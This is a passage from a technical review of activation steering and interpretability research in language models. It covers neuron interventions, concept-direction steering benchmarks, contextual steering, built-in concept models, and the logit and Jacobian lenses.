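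Each of the 286,000 neurons could still have one clear function, so none of this refutes Cammarata. But it suggests that a typical neuron, firing at its usual strength, has little effect on the next token. A device that turns up one neuron would then have to push it well beyond that strength or target one of the few neurons that strongly affect the next token at that moment.

Other objections are harder to weigh. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons explain the image model AlexNet less well than principal components, the directions along which its activations vary most. AlexNet dates from 2012, before the architectural improvements Cammarata credits, so the paper and Cammarata could both be right. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that nobody outside the leading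 labs can check whether the Goodfire methods work on models with unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to carry over.

### Pushing every neuron in Qwen3-8B

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers with 12,288 neurons each, or 442,368 in all. The makers of *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each neuron up and then down, which gives 884,736 cases, and asked "Who are you?" every time. If $v_n$ is the output vector of neuron $n$ in layer $L$, the push was

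$$h_L \leftarrow h_L \pm \alpha\, r_L\, \frac{v_n}{\lVert v_n \rVert}$$

The factor $r_L$ is the median length of the residual stream after layer $L$, measured over all prompt tokens except the first, and $\alpha$ is 1.25, 1, 0.75 or 0.5. The neuron determines only the direction of the push, and its ordinary activation doesn't affect the size. At $\alpha = 1$, the added vector is as long as the whole stream, which halfway through the model is the sum of the input embedding, the output of 18 layers of attention and the contributions of more than 220,000 neurons.

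The geometry shows how drastic this is. Suppose the neuron's vector is at right angles to the stream, as two unrelated vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions nearly are. The altered stream is then longer than before by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. Later layers rescale the stream before they read it, so the part they read of its original content shrinks to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

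of its former size. This is 89% at $\alpha = 0.5$, but only 62% at $\alpha = 1.25$, where the neuron's vector is the larger of the two parts. The stream has turned by about 51 degrees.

The makers first pushed each neuron at a strength of 1.25. If the reply was incoherent, they tried the next lower strength, and they kept the strongest push that gave a coherent reply. This took 1,891,603 replies, a little over two per case. In 34,220 cases, or 3.9%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. In another 35,074, the reply was off topic. More than nine in ten cases fall into neither group, so even a push of this size usually didn't give the model a new identity.

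The site lists several limits. The makers used only one prompt, and a neuron may act differently on others. Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sorted the replies, and no human has checked its labels. Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies change when the same prompt runs in a different batch, because tiny rounding differences can change which token the model picks. Clear personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 reappeared when the makers reran them in three different batch layouts.

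The method's most serious gap is that it describes no control with random directions. A random vector of length $1.25\, r_L$ would also swamp much of the stream, and might also make the model claim to be a virus or a sea captain. If random vectors did this in 3.9% of cases, we would learn something about how Qwen3-8B behaves under a large disturbance, but little about its neurons. The control could use the same code, prompt and judge. It would also help to know how often a persona matches the texts that normally activate its neuron. Until someone runs such tests, the library shows that pushing along one neuron's output vector can change the model's answer, but not that neurons are better places to push than any others.

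### Turning a neuron up or down where it is already active

Arora and colleagues made a far smaller change. They multiplied a neuron's own activation $a_i$ by a factor $\alpha$, which changes the residual stream by

$$(\alpha - 1)\, a_i\, v_i$$

With $\alpha$ between 0 and 2, this is never larger than what the neuron was already contributing.

The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Getting to "Austin" takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. For this question, their method picked out 257 neurons with a large estimated effect on the output. Using automatically written descriptions of these neurons, they chose 23 and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. This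 changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the general idea of a state. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

Next they scaled only the strongest neuron from the "say a capital" group on 50 such questions. In most of them, some factor between 0 and 2 flipped the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". By this point in the network, the model has already computed both answers, and a modest change to the neuron determines which one it outputs.

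Scaling only works on neurons that the text has already activated, because multiplying an activation near zero leaves it near zero. It could not bring a bridge into a soup recipe, for example. To introduce a new concept, the experimenter has to add a neuron's output vector directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in several open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They think of a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on, so adding its output vector directly bypasses the switch. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, automatic descriptions, and the tokens that their output vectors promote. The vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did, without any training or labelled examples. If this holds for other models and concepts, the neuron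 output vectors already in every model are much more useful than the field had assumed.

### From one neuron to a set

Other experiments needed many units. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, searched for small sets of "neurons" that make a model carry out a task, such as translating a word into French, when the prompt contains only the word. These "neurons" are the individual numbers that attention heads produce, so their counts aren't directly comparable with those for the feed-forward neurons discussed so far. The researchers measured how much each number differs between prompts with ten worked examples and prompts with none, and estimated how much adding that difference would help the model answer correctly. They then repeatedly adjusted which numbers to change and by how much.

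For many of the 12 tasks, changing between 4 and 32 numbers was enough to steer the model. Changing 64, fewer than one in a thousand, raised average accuracy in three models from between 1% and 28% to between 86% and 98%. Changing one number at a time was much less reliable. When Ernst and colleagues separately pushed the 16 numbers that should have helped the French translation most, some made the correct word less likely.

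They also found that pairs interact, and a simplified version of one of their examples shows why. Suppose a later part of the network multiplies two activations, $a$ and $b$, as attention and newer feed-forward blocks do. Raising them by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ changes the product by

$$(a+\delta_1)(b+\delta_2) - ab = b\,\delta_1 + a\,\delta_2 + \delta_1\delta_2$$

If $a$ and $b$ both start at zero, raising either one alone has no effect, but raising both does. A search that tests units one at a time would miss both.

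Ernst and colleagues also steered open-ended text towards concepts from AxBench in two sizes of Gemma 2. Sets of 1,024 numbers did about as well as recent methods that change the whole stream, and smaller sets did somewhat worse. They then examined sets of 256 numbers in the 9-billion-parameter model, keeping the 150 text concepts that steered well. The sets overlapped heavily, with 81 numbers appearing in more than 80% of them. These shared numbers made up at least a quarter of an average set and probably have more to do with expressing concepts in general than with any one concept, so finding 256 numbers that steer text towards bridges wouldn't mean that the model stores "bridge" in those 256 places.

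Changing many neurons does not guarantee control either. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) had Llama 3 8B read 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and name the Big Five trait, such as extraversion or agreeableness, that each one describes. For every trait, they ranked the feed-forward neurons by how well their activations identified the statements about it. They then set the top 30% to the high end of their normal range and suppressed the neurons for the statement's true trait.

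At layer 16, this switched a linear probe's prediction to the chosen trait in more than 80% of cases for some traits. The model's own answers were harder to change. Even changing the top 30% of neurons across the whole model, more than 100,000 of them, switched the answer to the chosen trait in at most about half of cases. The answer often switched to a third trait instead, usually extraversion. Changing layer 16 alone had almost no effect on the answers.

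One likely reason for the gap is that the probe reads the altered activations directly, while the answer depends on what the later layers do with them. The choice of neurons probably matters too. Harada and Hamada selected neurons that respond to a trait in the text, whereas Arora and colleagues selected them by their estimated effect on the output. That would help explain why changing one neuron could have more effect in the capitals test than changing a hundred thousand did here.

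### When one neuron is enough

One neuron can be enough if its output vector already promotes the wanted concept and the model is close to a decision that the concept would tip. The capitals test is the clearest case. Without such a decision, one neuron may still work, but the experimenter has to push it much harder, which degrades the other content of the stream. It is still unknown how often this harder push works better than a random push.

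Researchers can also build models in which single units have more effect on the output. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, trained models that keep only the 64 largest numbers in the residual stream after most layers. Amplifying one of these numbers, which responds to the word "work", steered the text towards work. But their largest version scored 33% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 64% for an ordinary model of the same width and depth.

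Changing a set of neurons works better than changing one when several parts of the model have to change together, as in the French translations, or when the aim is to remove something. Activating one neuron can make the model say "John", but silencing that neuron may not stop the model from saying the name, because other neurons may also produce it. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

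An experimenter steering toward "bridge" can reasonably start with the neurons whose output vectors promote the word. If none of them works at a strength that leaves the recipe readable, the experimenter can combine several. Within one layer, this amounts to choosing a direction.

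## How well do concept directions steer a model's text?

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Templeton and colleagues had used the same feature to make the model describe itself as the bridge.

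The bridge feature mostly changed what the model wrote about, but other features changed how the model handled a task. Templeton and colleagues found one that responds to errors in code. When they clamped it to three times its maximum on correct Python code, the model continued with an error message for a bug that didn't exist. When they clamped it to a large negative value on code with a misspelled variable, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the typo. Another feature responds to functions that add numbers. When they clamped it to five times its maximum and gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and wrote that the function returns the sum.

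These are selected examples, so they don't show how often steering works. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes an attempt to repeat the demonstration in the open model Llama 3.1 8B, using the Eiffel Tower as the concept. This was harder than expected.

### Tests on hundreds of concepts

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues steered open models towards 512 concepts in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Science, February 2026). The concepts fall into five classes, according to MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*: fears (of marriage, or of buttons), moods, favourite places, experts, and personas such as Ada Lovelace. For each concept, the researchers trained a small predictor to distinguish activations with the concept from those without it, then steered along the direction that affected the predictor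 most.

Finding a direction took less than a minute on one graphics processor and required fewer than 500 examples, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. The method also worked in Chinese and Hindi, and the researchers could combine directions to steer towards several concepts at once. They found newer and larger models easier to steer. They could not test closed models such as Claude, because the method needs access to a model's activations.

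AxBench, the benchmark from Wu and colleagues, set a stricter test by requiring the steered model to go on doing what the user asked. It covers two sizes of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and two layers in each. For each layer, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts from the labels of a published set of SAE features. The steered model then answered ten everyday instructions per concept, and a judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

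$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

The overall score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. Suppose the instruction asks for a soup recipe and the concept is "bridge". A fluent essay about bridges with no recipe scores 0, as does a perfect recipe that never mentions a bridge. A good recipe that mentions a bridge in passing might get 1, 2 and 2 points, for an overall score of 1.5. Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and computed the score on the other half.

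In Wu and colleagues' comparison, prompting (asking the model in words to include the concept) beat every steering method, and fine-tuning came second. Their own trained vector, ReFT-r1, was the only steering method that came close to these two. SAE features, the technique behind Golden Gate Claude, did worse than a plain difference of means.

Some of the gap may come from the test. Robertson and colleagues point out that the best layer differs from concept to concept, so a benchmark with one or two fixed layers can make a good direction look useless. AxBench also favours prompting because each of its concepts comes with a written description that a prompt can use. Robertson and colleagues list newer trained methods (BiPO, RePS and HyperSteer) that can achieve strong control, although these take more training and have more settings to tune. The gap has probably narrowed since early 2025.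 Prompting is still the better choice for someone who only wants a recipe with a bridge in it. Steering is more interesting as an experiment, because the model's input need not mention bridges.

### Too little, enough and too much

In nearly every steering experiment, weak steering has no visible effect, stronger steering brings the concept into the text, and even stronger steering makes the text repetitive and nonsensical.

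A simple calculation shows why the useful range can be narrow. Suppose the model gives the word "bridge" a probability of $p$ at each position, and each unit of strength adds one point to the word's score. With strength $\alpha$, the probability becomes

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\alpha}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\alpha}}$$

If $p$ is one in ten thousand, an answer of 200 tokens comes out like this:

| Strength | Probability at each position | Expected mentions in 200 tokens |
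|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.4 |
| 6 | 3.9% | 8 |
| 9 | 45% | 90 |
| 12 | 94% | 188 |

At a strength of 3, most answers still don't mention a bridge. At 6 the concept is clearly present, and at 9 almost every second word is "bridge". The push stays the same after the model has written the word, so nothing in the calculation prevents the model from writing it again. In a real model, the later layers respond to the text so far and can prevent some repetition. But a strong push also makes everything else in the residual stream relatively smaller, so the text strays from the recipe too.

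Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the usable range of steering strengths for 29 features from Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. Researchers steered with each feature at nine strengths between −20 and 20 and gave the steered model MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was about the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers.

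At steering strengths between −5 and 5, the features often had the expected effect. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 made the model choose anti-abortion answers 50% more often. Turning up a feature labelled "multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 lowered a measure of age bias by 17% and one of disability bias by 7%.

The side effects were harder to predict. The "gender bias awareness" feature, which responds to discussions of gender bias, raised the gender-bias score by 10%, although its label might suggest the opposite. It also raised the age-bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature changed the model's answers about immigration by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for the immigration feature. Anthropic chose and labelled the features by the texts that activate them, and those texts don't necessarily show how a feature affects the output. Harada and Hamada found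 the same problem with neurons for psychological traits.

The study covers only 29 features out of millions, and the researchers estimated each answer's probability from ten samples, so the smaller differences may be noise. They also steered the model while it processed the question, which may have changed how it interpreted the question. Prompting may have side effects too, since in preliminary tests on abortion and immigration it was about as precise as steering with features.

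### Angle and length

Adding the same vector with the same strength can change one token's activation a lot and another's hardly at all. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, explain this by separating an activation's direction from its length. Let $r$ be the length of the activation, $s$ a concept direction of length one, and $c$ the cosine of the angle between them. They call $c$ the concept score. It is 1 if the activation points exactly along the concept direction and 0 if the two are at right angles. Adding $\alpha s$ changes both the length and the score:

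$$r' = \sqrt{r^2 + 2\alpha r c + \alpha^2}, \qquad c' = \frac{rc + \alpha}{r'}$$

The same steering strength changes the direction of a short activation more than that of a long one. Suppose two tokens have activations at right angles to the concept, with lengths 10 and 40. Steering with a strength of 10 gives the short activation a concept score of 0.71 and makes it 41% longer, but gives the long one a score of only 0.24 and makes it 3% longer. The long activation would need a strength of 40 to reach 0.71, and at that strength the short one would consist almost entirely of the concept.

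This matters more for some models than others. Aparin and Gaintseva found that lengths are fairly uniform in the middle and later layers of most Llama and Qwen models, but vary much more in Gemma 2. AxBench used Gemma 2 and applied one strength per concept to all tokens, which may be another reason plain addition did poorly there.

The next experiment tested whether the direction or the length of an activation carries the concept. Linear probes were trained on the activations of seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes given only an activation's direction did nearly as well as probes given the whole activation, while those given only its length did little better than chance.

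That might suggest rotating each activation towards the concept and keeping its length fixed, as some recent methods do. But length affects the quality of the text. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated every activation to the same concept score and then multiplied its length by a factor $\beta$ between 0.9 and 1.2:

$$y = \beta r\left(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\; v\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the chosen score, and $v$ is the direction of the part of the activation unrelated to the concept. Changing $\beta$ made little difference to how well the concept came through, but at a score of 0.7, $\beta = 1.2$ always gave the lowest perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Allowing a longer vector lowered perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8. The best value of $\beta$ could be higher, since 1.2 was the largest value tested. Plain addition lengthens an activation by about 40% when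 it raises the score from 0 to 0.7.

They explain this by the limited room in a vector of fixed length, where a strong concept leaves less for everything else. Another possible explanation is that each later layer rescales the stream before using it, so lengthening the vector doesn't change the next layer's rescaled input. But it makes that layer's own contribution relatively smaller, which may weaken the steering's effect on later layers. Under either explanation, a single strength $\alpha$ controls two things, and an experimenter would do better to set them separately.

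### Concepts that only looked unsteerable

When steering fails, the model may have no usable direction for the concept, or the experimenter may have looked for it in the wrong place. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, February 2026) showed that the second explanation accounts for hundreds of failures. Radhakrishnan had also worked on the Science paper, and the team tested that paper's procedure on its 512 concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. The procedure steered the model successfully towards fewer than half of them.

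The choice of token accounted for much of the failure. Every prompt in this model's chat format ends with the same four tokens, which announce the model's turn: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The Science paper took its activations from the marker that closes the header. These are the success rates for directions from each of the four:

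| Token | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header opens | 75% | 77% | 46% | 36% | 73% | 61% |
| "assistant" | 9% | 7% | 25% | 14% | 79% | 27% |
| Header closes | 10% | 20% | 63% | 55% | 99% | 49% |
| Line break | 12% | 23% | 33% | 34% | 97% | 40% |
| Chosen by attention | 73% | 78% | 63% | 79% | 99% | 78% |

For Llama, the success rate at the closing marker is 99% for moods but only 10% for fears. Two tokens earlier, it is 73% for moods and 75% for fears, so testing only the closing marker would wrongly suggest that Llama has hardly any usable directions for fears.

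The best token can also differ between layers. With four tokens and 32 layers, there are $4^{32}$ combinations, or about 18 quintillion, which is too many to try. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead used attention to choose the tokens. Half of their training prompts begin with a sentence that calls up the concept, such as an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. At each layer, they picked the token that attended most to that sentence, reasoning that it had picked up the most of the concept. This alone raised the average to 78%.

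They made two more changes. They labelled each prompt by how much the token attended to the opening sentence, rather than by whether the prompt had the concept, because that sentence affects some prompts more than others. They also steered only at layers where this attention was clearly above chance. Together, the changes brought the success rate to about 95%. This figure isn't comparable to AxBench's scores, which also depend on fluency and on following an unrelated instruction. But the model, the concepts and the evaluation were the same before and after, so at least 200 concepts went from failure to success.

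Robertson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. For some of their concepts, many combinations of layer and strength work about equally well, but for others a small error in either setting ruins the result. They ranked the layers by how consistent the concept's direction was across prompts and searched only the top 15, which reduced the number of trials needed to get close to the best result by about 40%. Some concepts remained difficult even with a good search, mainly those whose direction changes from question to question, so bad settings explain many but not all of the failures.

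*SteeringControl* (2025) compared five popular methods on two open models and found that success depends on the combination of method, model and behaviour. Poor combinations severely affected behaviours that the steering was not meant to change. An overall success rate for steering is therefore little help in predicting how steering with one concept will affect one model.

### A strength that depends on the text

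Even with a good layer and direction, one fixed strength may be too weak for one sentence and too strong for the next. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, let the strength depend on the activation itself. At each layer, their method, CLAS, keeps a fixed concept direction $d$ and learns a second vector $g$ and a constant $b$:

$$h' = h + (g \cdot h + b)\, d$$

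The number in brackets is the strength, which the model recomputes at every token. If $g$ is zero, the strength is always $b$ and the method is ordinary steering. If $g = -d$, where $d$ has length one, the method sets the activation's component along $d$ to exactly $b$, much as clamping does for an SAE feature. Training can produce either of these cases or something in between. It adjusts only $g$ and $b$, so that the steered model gives high probability to a set of example answers.

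Hsu and colleagues tested 11 tasks on four models. They used up to 200 labelled prompts to find each direction and ten example answers to set the strength. Steering had to produce behaviour that the prompts never asked for, such as reasoning step by step, translating an English sentence, or writing in an overblown style.

For simple changes of tone, a fixed strength worked about as well as CLAS. It scored 86% for positive sentiment, compared with 87.5% for CLAS, and did slightly better than CLAS on overblown style. CLAS did much better on more complex tasks, raising the score from 42% to 76% for step-by-step reasoning, from 43% to 65% for translation, and from 59% to 94% for avoiding repetition. Unlike a change of tone, which can be the same at every token, translation requires different words at each step. These scores are averages over four models that differed a lot, so the exact sizes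 of the gains are uncertain.

Varying the strength also lets CLAS steer parts of one answer differently. In a test where the model filled in several fields of a structured record, CLAS pushed the sentiment of two fields in opposite directions and left a third, which held copied text, unchanged. A fixed strength could only push the whole record in one direction.

But varying the strength isn't enough by itself. An earlier method, DSAS, uses a detector to decide when to steer and scales the result by one overall number. It did no better than a fixed strength on most models. Hsu and colleagues think this is because a detector learns when the concept is relevant, not how strongly to steer.

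Over ten of the tasks, CLAS outscored LoRA and ReFT, two methods that fine-tune a model by training a small number of added parameters, on the three larger models. On Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, CLAS scored 86%, compared with 79% for LoRA and 77% for ReFT. Both fine-tuning methods did better than CLAS on the smallest model, which has one billion parameters. The comparison used very little training data, which suits CLAS because it already has a direction to start from. Steering towards one task could also lower scores on others. The loss was small for broad instruction-following but could be large for narrow tasks, so a general test may miss most of the damage.

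### Random directions as a control

If steering works because $d$ stands for the concept, it should fail with an arbitrary vector in place of $d$. Hsu and colleagues ran this control with random directions and with what they call a single neuron, which is really the first number of the residual stream at each layer. No single number in the stream is special, so this is in effect one more arbitrary direction. The table gives average scores over the 11 tasks:

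| Model | Fixed strength: concept | Fixed strength: random | Fixed strength: one number | CLAS: concept | CLAS: random | CLAS: one number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 51.3% | 22.9% | 21.3% | 58.9% | 46.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1% | 32.0% | 29.0% | 86.5% | 72.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 24.7% | 19.3% | 83.6% | 63.1% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4% | 35.6% | 30.5% | 88.0% | 65.6% | 66.6% |

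At a fixed strength, steering with the concept direction scored at least twice as high as steering with an arbitrary direction in every model. The two interventions came from the same procedure and differed only in direction, so this is good evidence that ordinary steering works and that its effect depends on the direction as well as the strength.

With CLAS, the choice of direction mattered much less. Random directions did about as well as concept directions on six of the tasks, including mathematics, coding and translation. In Qwen2.5-7B, a random direction with a learned strength beat the concept direction with a fixed one. This is probably because $g$ and $b$ hold a lot of information learned from the example answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in the stream, training adjusts about 131,000 values, which determine how far to push and which way at every token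 and layer. Well-timed pushes along a meaningless direction can apparently trigger a skill that the model already has.

The direction still matters for detecting a concept. Hsu and colleagues tested whether an activation's component along each direction could show if a prompt contained the concept. Averaged over layers, the concept directions were right 93 to 97% of the time and random ones 64 to 69%. The six tasks where random directions kept up with concept directions did not include sentiment or writing style, which seem closer to "bring in bridges" than translation does. An experimenter who wants to learn something about the concept "bridge" should therefore use a fixed strength, or run the random control alongside CLAS, because the learned strengths could otherwise account for most of the effect.

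### Models with concept directions built in

All these methods look for directions in a model that wasn't trained to have them. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, instead built such directions into Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model.

To label the training text for Steerling-8B, the team extracted hundreds of millions of short tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a labelling model, which marked the concepts in over a trillion tokens. Steerling-8B learned to predict these labels as well as the text. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens and can fill in several at once.

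Its concepts sit between the last transformer layer and the unembedding. In simplified form, the vector that reaches the unembedding is a sum of concept directions $a_i$, each multiplied by an amount $z_i$, plus a remainder $u$ for everything that the list of concepts doesn't cover. The score of token $w$, whose unembedding vector is $e_w$, is then

$$s_w = \sum_i z_i\,(a_i \cdot e_w) + u \cdot e_w$$

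Raising the amount of "bridge" by $\delta$ changes the score of each token $w$ by exactly $\delta\,(a_{\text{bridge}} \cdot e_w)$, since there are no later layers to alter the effect. The experimenter doesn't have to search for a layer or check whether the direction is right, because the model uses these directions every time it predicts a token.

Building in concepts seems to reduce a model's performance only slightly. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Madsen and colleagues also trained series of smaller models with and without concepts. The models with concepts were slightly worse, but the gap didn't grow with size, and their directions matched human labels better as the models got bigger. Their largest model is still small by 2026 standards, so the trend would have to continue much further to apply to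 frontier models.

Even when we know exactly how the scores will change, too large a $\delta$ can still make the recipe unreadable, because this model would repeat itself like any other. The built-in concepts also act at the end of the network, after the layers have processed the current token. Turning up "bridge" there makes certain words more likely, but the concept can't affect the layers' computation until those words are in the text.

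## Why act on the middle layers?

Most steering experiments act on the middle of the network, although Steerling-8B is steered at the end. The usual reason given for using the middle is that layers have roughly separate roles. In this account, early layers interpret the input, for instance by joining "Golden" and "Gate" into one name. Middle layers hold more abstract content, such as the subject of the text or a fact that the answer depends on. The last layers determine the next token.

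We know from the transformer's design what the residual stream holds at its start and end. It is harder to tell what it holds in between, because the stream is a vector of several thousand unlabeled numbers.

### The logit lens

The simplest way to read a middle layer is the logit lens, from 2020. It skips all the remaining layers and applies the unembedding at once:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\right)$$

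Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, whose rows are the token vectors $e_w$, and "norm" is the rescaling the model normally applies just before multiplying by $W_U$. *J-Space* applies this to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers give vague continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

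The logit lens assumes that a middle layer and the last layer use the same direction for "spider". But a layer can read a concept along one direction and write it along another, so the assumption becomes less accurate the further a layer is from the output.

### From a small change to a direction for every token

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Suppose we add a tiny vector $\delta$ to the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and let the model run on. At the same position or a later one, $t'$, the final vector then changes by approximately

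$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\;\delta$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a square table of numbers. Each entry is how much one number in the final vector changes per unit of change in one number in the middle vector. The approximation is good only while $\delta$ is small.

A Jacobian from a single text mixes up what a direction generally makes the model say and what this text happens to do with it. To isolate the general part, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over all pairs of positions in a thousand passages of 128 tokens:

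$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

This gives one matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers above it. The J-lens applies that matrix and then the unembedding:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

If $J_\ell$ changed nothing, this would be the logit lens again. Leaving the rescaling aside, the score of token $w$ is

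$$e_w \cdot (J_\ell h) = (J_\ell^\top e_w)\cdot h = v_w \cdot h$$

where $J_\ell^\top$ is $J_\ell$ with its rows and columns exchanged. So every token in the vocabulary gets a direction $v_w$ of its own at every layer. The dot product of an activation with $v_w$ estimates how strongly that activation disposes the model to say $w$, now or later.

The same vector can also be used to steer the model. A small change $\delta$ raises the token's score by $v_w \cdot \delta$ on average, and for a given length of $\delta$ this increase is largest when $\delta$ points along $v_w$. As *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out, the J-lens direction is therefore the one that raises a token's score fastest on average across many contexts, though this holds only for small changes.

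Two numbers are enough to show the difference from the logit lens. Let "bridge" have the unembedding vector (0, 1), and suppose that the later layers on average add twice the first number to the second. Then

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_{\text{bridge}} = (2, 1)$$

For the activation (3, 0), the logit lens gives "bridge" a score of 0 because the second number is still 0, while the J-lens gives it a score of 6. In Gemma 3 4B, the J-lens detects "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens detects it.

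Most of the J-lens's measured gain over the logit lens comes from counting later positions. In his invited commentary, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) notes that a J-lens restricted to the current position does only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests. He gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Models look up "basketball" at the token "Jordan", along with other facts such as "Chicago", before the word "sport" appears. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word at that point but likely to come later.

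Averaging has a price. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. They show that the matrix's response to a direction $v$ of length one is a product of three factors:

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;\rho_c(v)$$

The factor $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer. The other two factors, $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$, lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across token positions and across texts, respectively. The J-lens therefore favours directions with large, consistent effects, and it can miss a concept that is used differently in different texts. None of the factors measures how much of a typical activation lies along $v$, so a direction can strongly affect the output while accounting for very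 little of the activation.

### Where the readable content lies

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the model, the top tokens were mostly noise. From about 38% of the depth, the scores concentrated on a few tokens, and the same token tended to stay on top from one position to the next, as a topic would. Both tendencies weakened at about 92%, where the top token was increasingly the one the model was about to write.

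The content of the middle layers can change in the same order as the steps of a problem. Claude Opus 4.5 was given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which takes three steps. The top-ranked item was 21 at about 71% of the model's depth, then 42 at about 79%, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

The number of J-lens directions is larger than the number of dimensions, so with enough of them one could build any activation at all. J-space therefore allows only a few at a time, and only in positive amounts:

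$$h \approx \sum_{w \in S} c_w v_w, \qquad c_w \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

Gurnee and colleagues chose $k$ by adding directions until the next one improved the approximation no more than a random direction would. This took about 25 directions at a typical position in the middle band and almost none in the first third of the model. The 25 directions explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions explained. Most of the remaining variance seems to reflect grammar and bookkeeping, such as whether the text is in a section heading.

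Twenty-five directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas because some are closely related. After Sonnet 4.5 had read the single word "shark" in a list, its top tokens included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the words in a list were unrelated, only about six of the words it had read appeared anywhere in the band, and only one or two appeared at a single layer.

Gurnee and colleagues also fed single directions into the next layer's feed-forward block and compared the size of the output with that for random directions. For J-lens directions, the output was about as large as for random ones before the band, up to roughly ten times as large within it, and smaller again near the end. This would explain why a modest push along a concept direction has a large effect in the middle layers. For the output vectors of single neurons, the ratio stayed near 1 throughout, so a random-direction control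 for *Neuron Persona Library* seems even more necessary. The test fed in each direction without the rest of the residual stream, so the exact ratios may not hold when the model processes real text.

### A word that is half one country and half another

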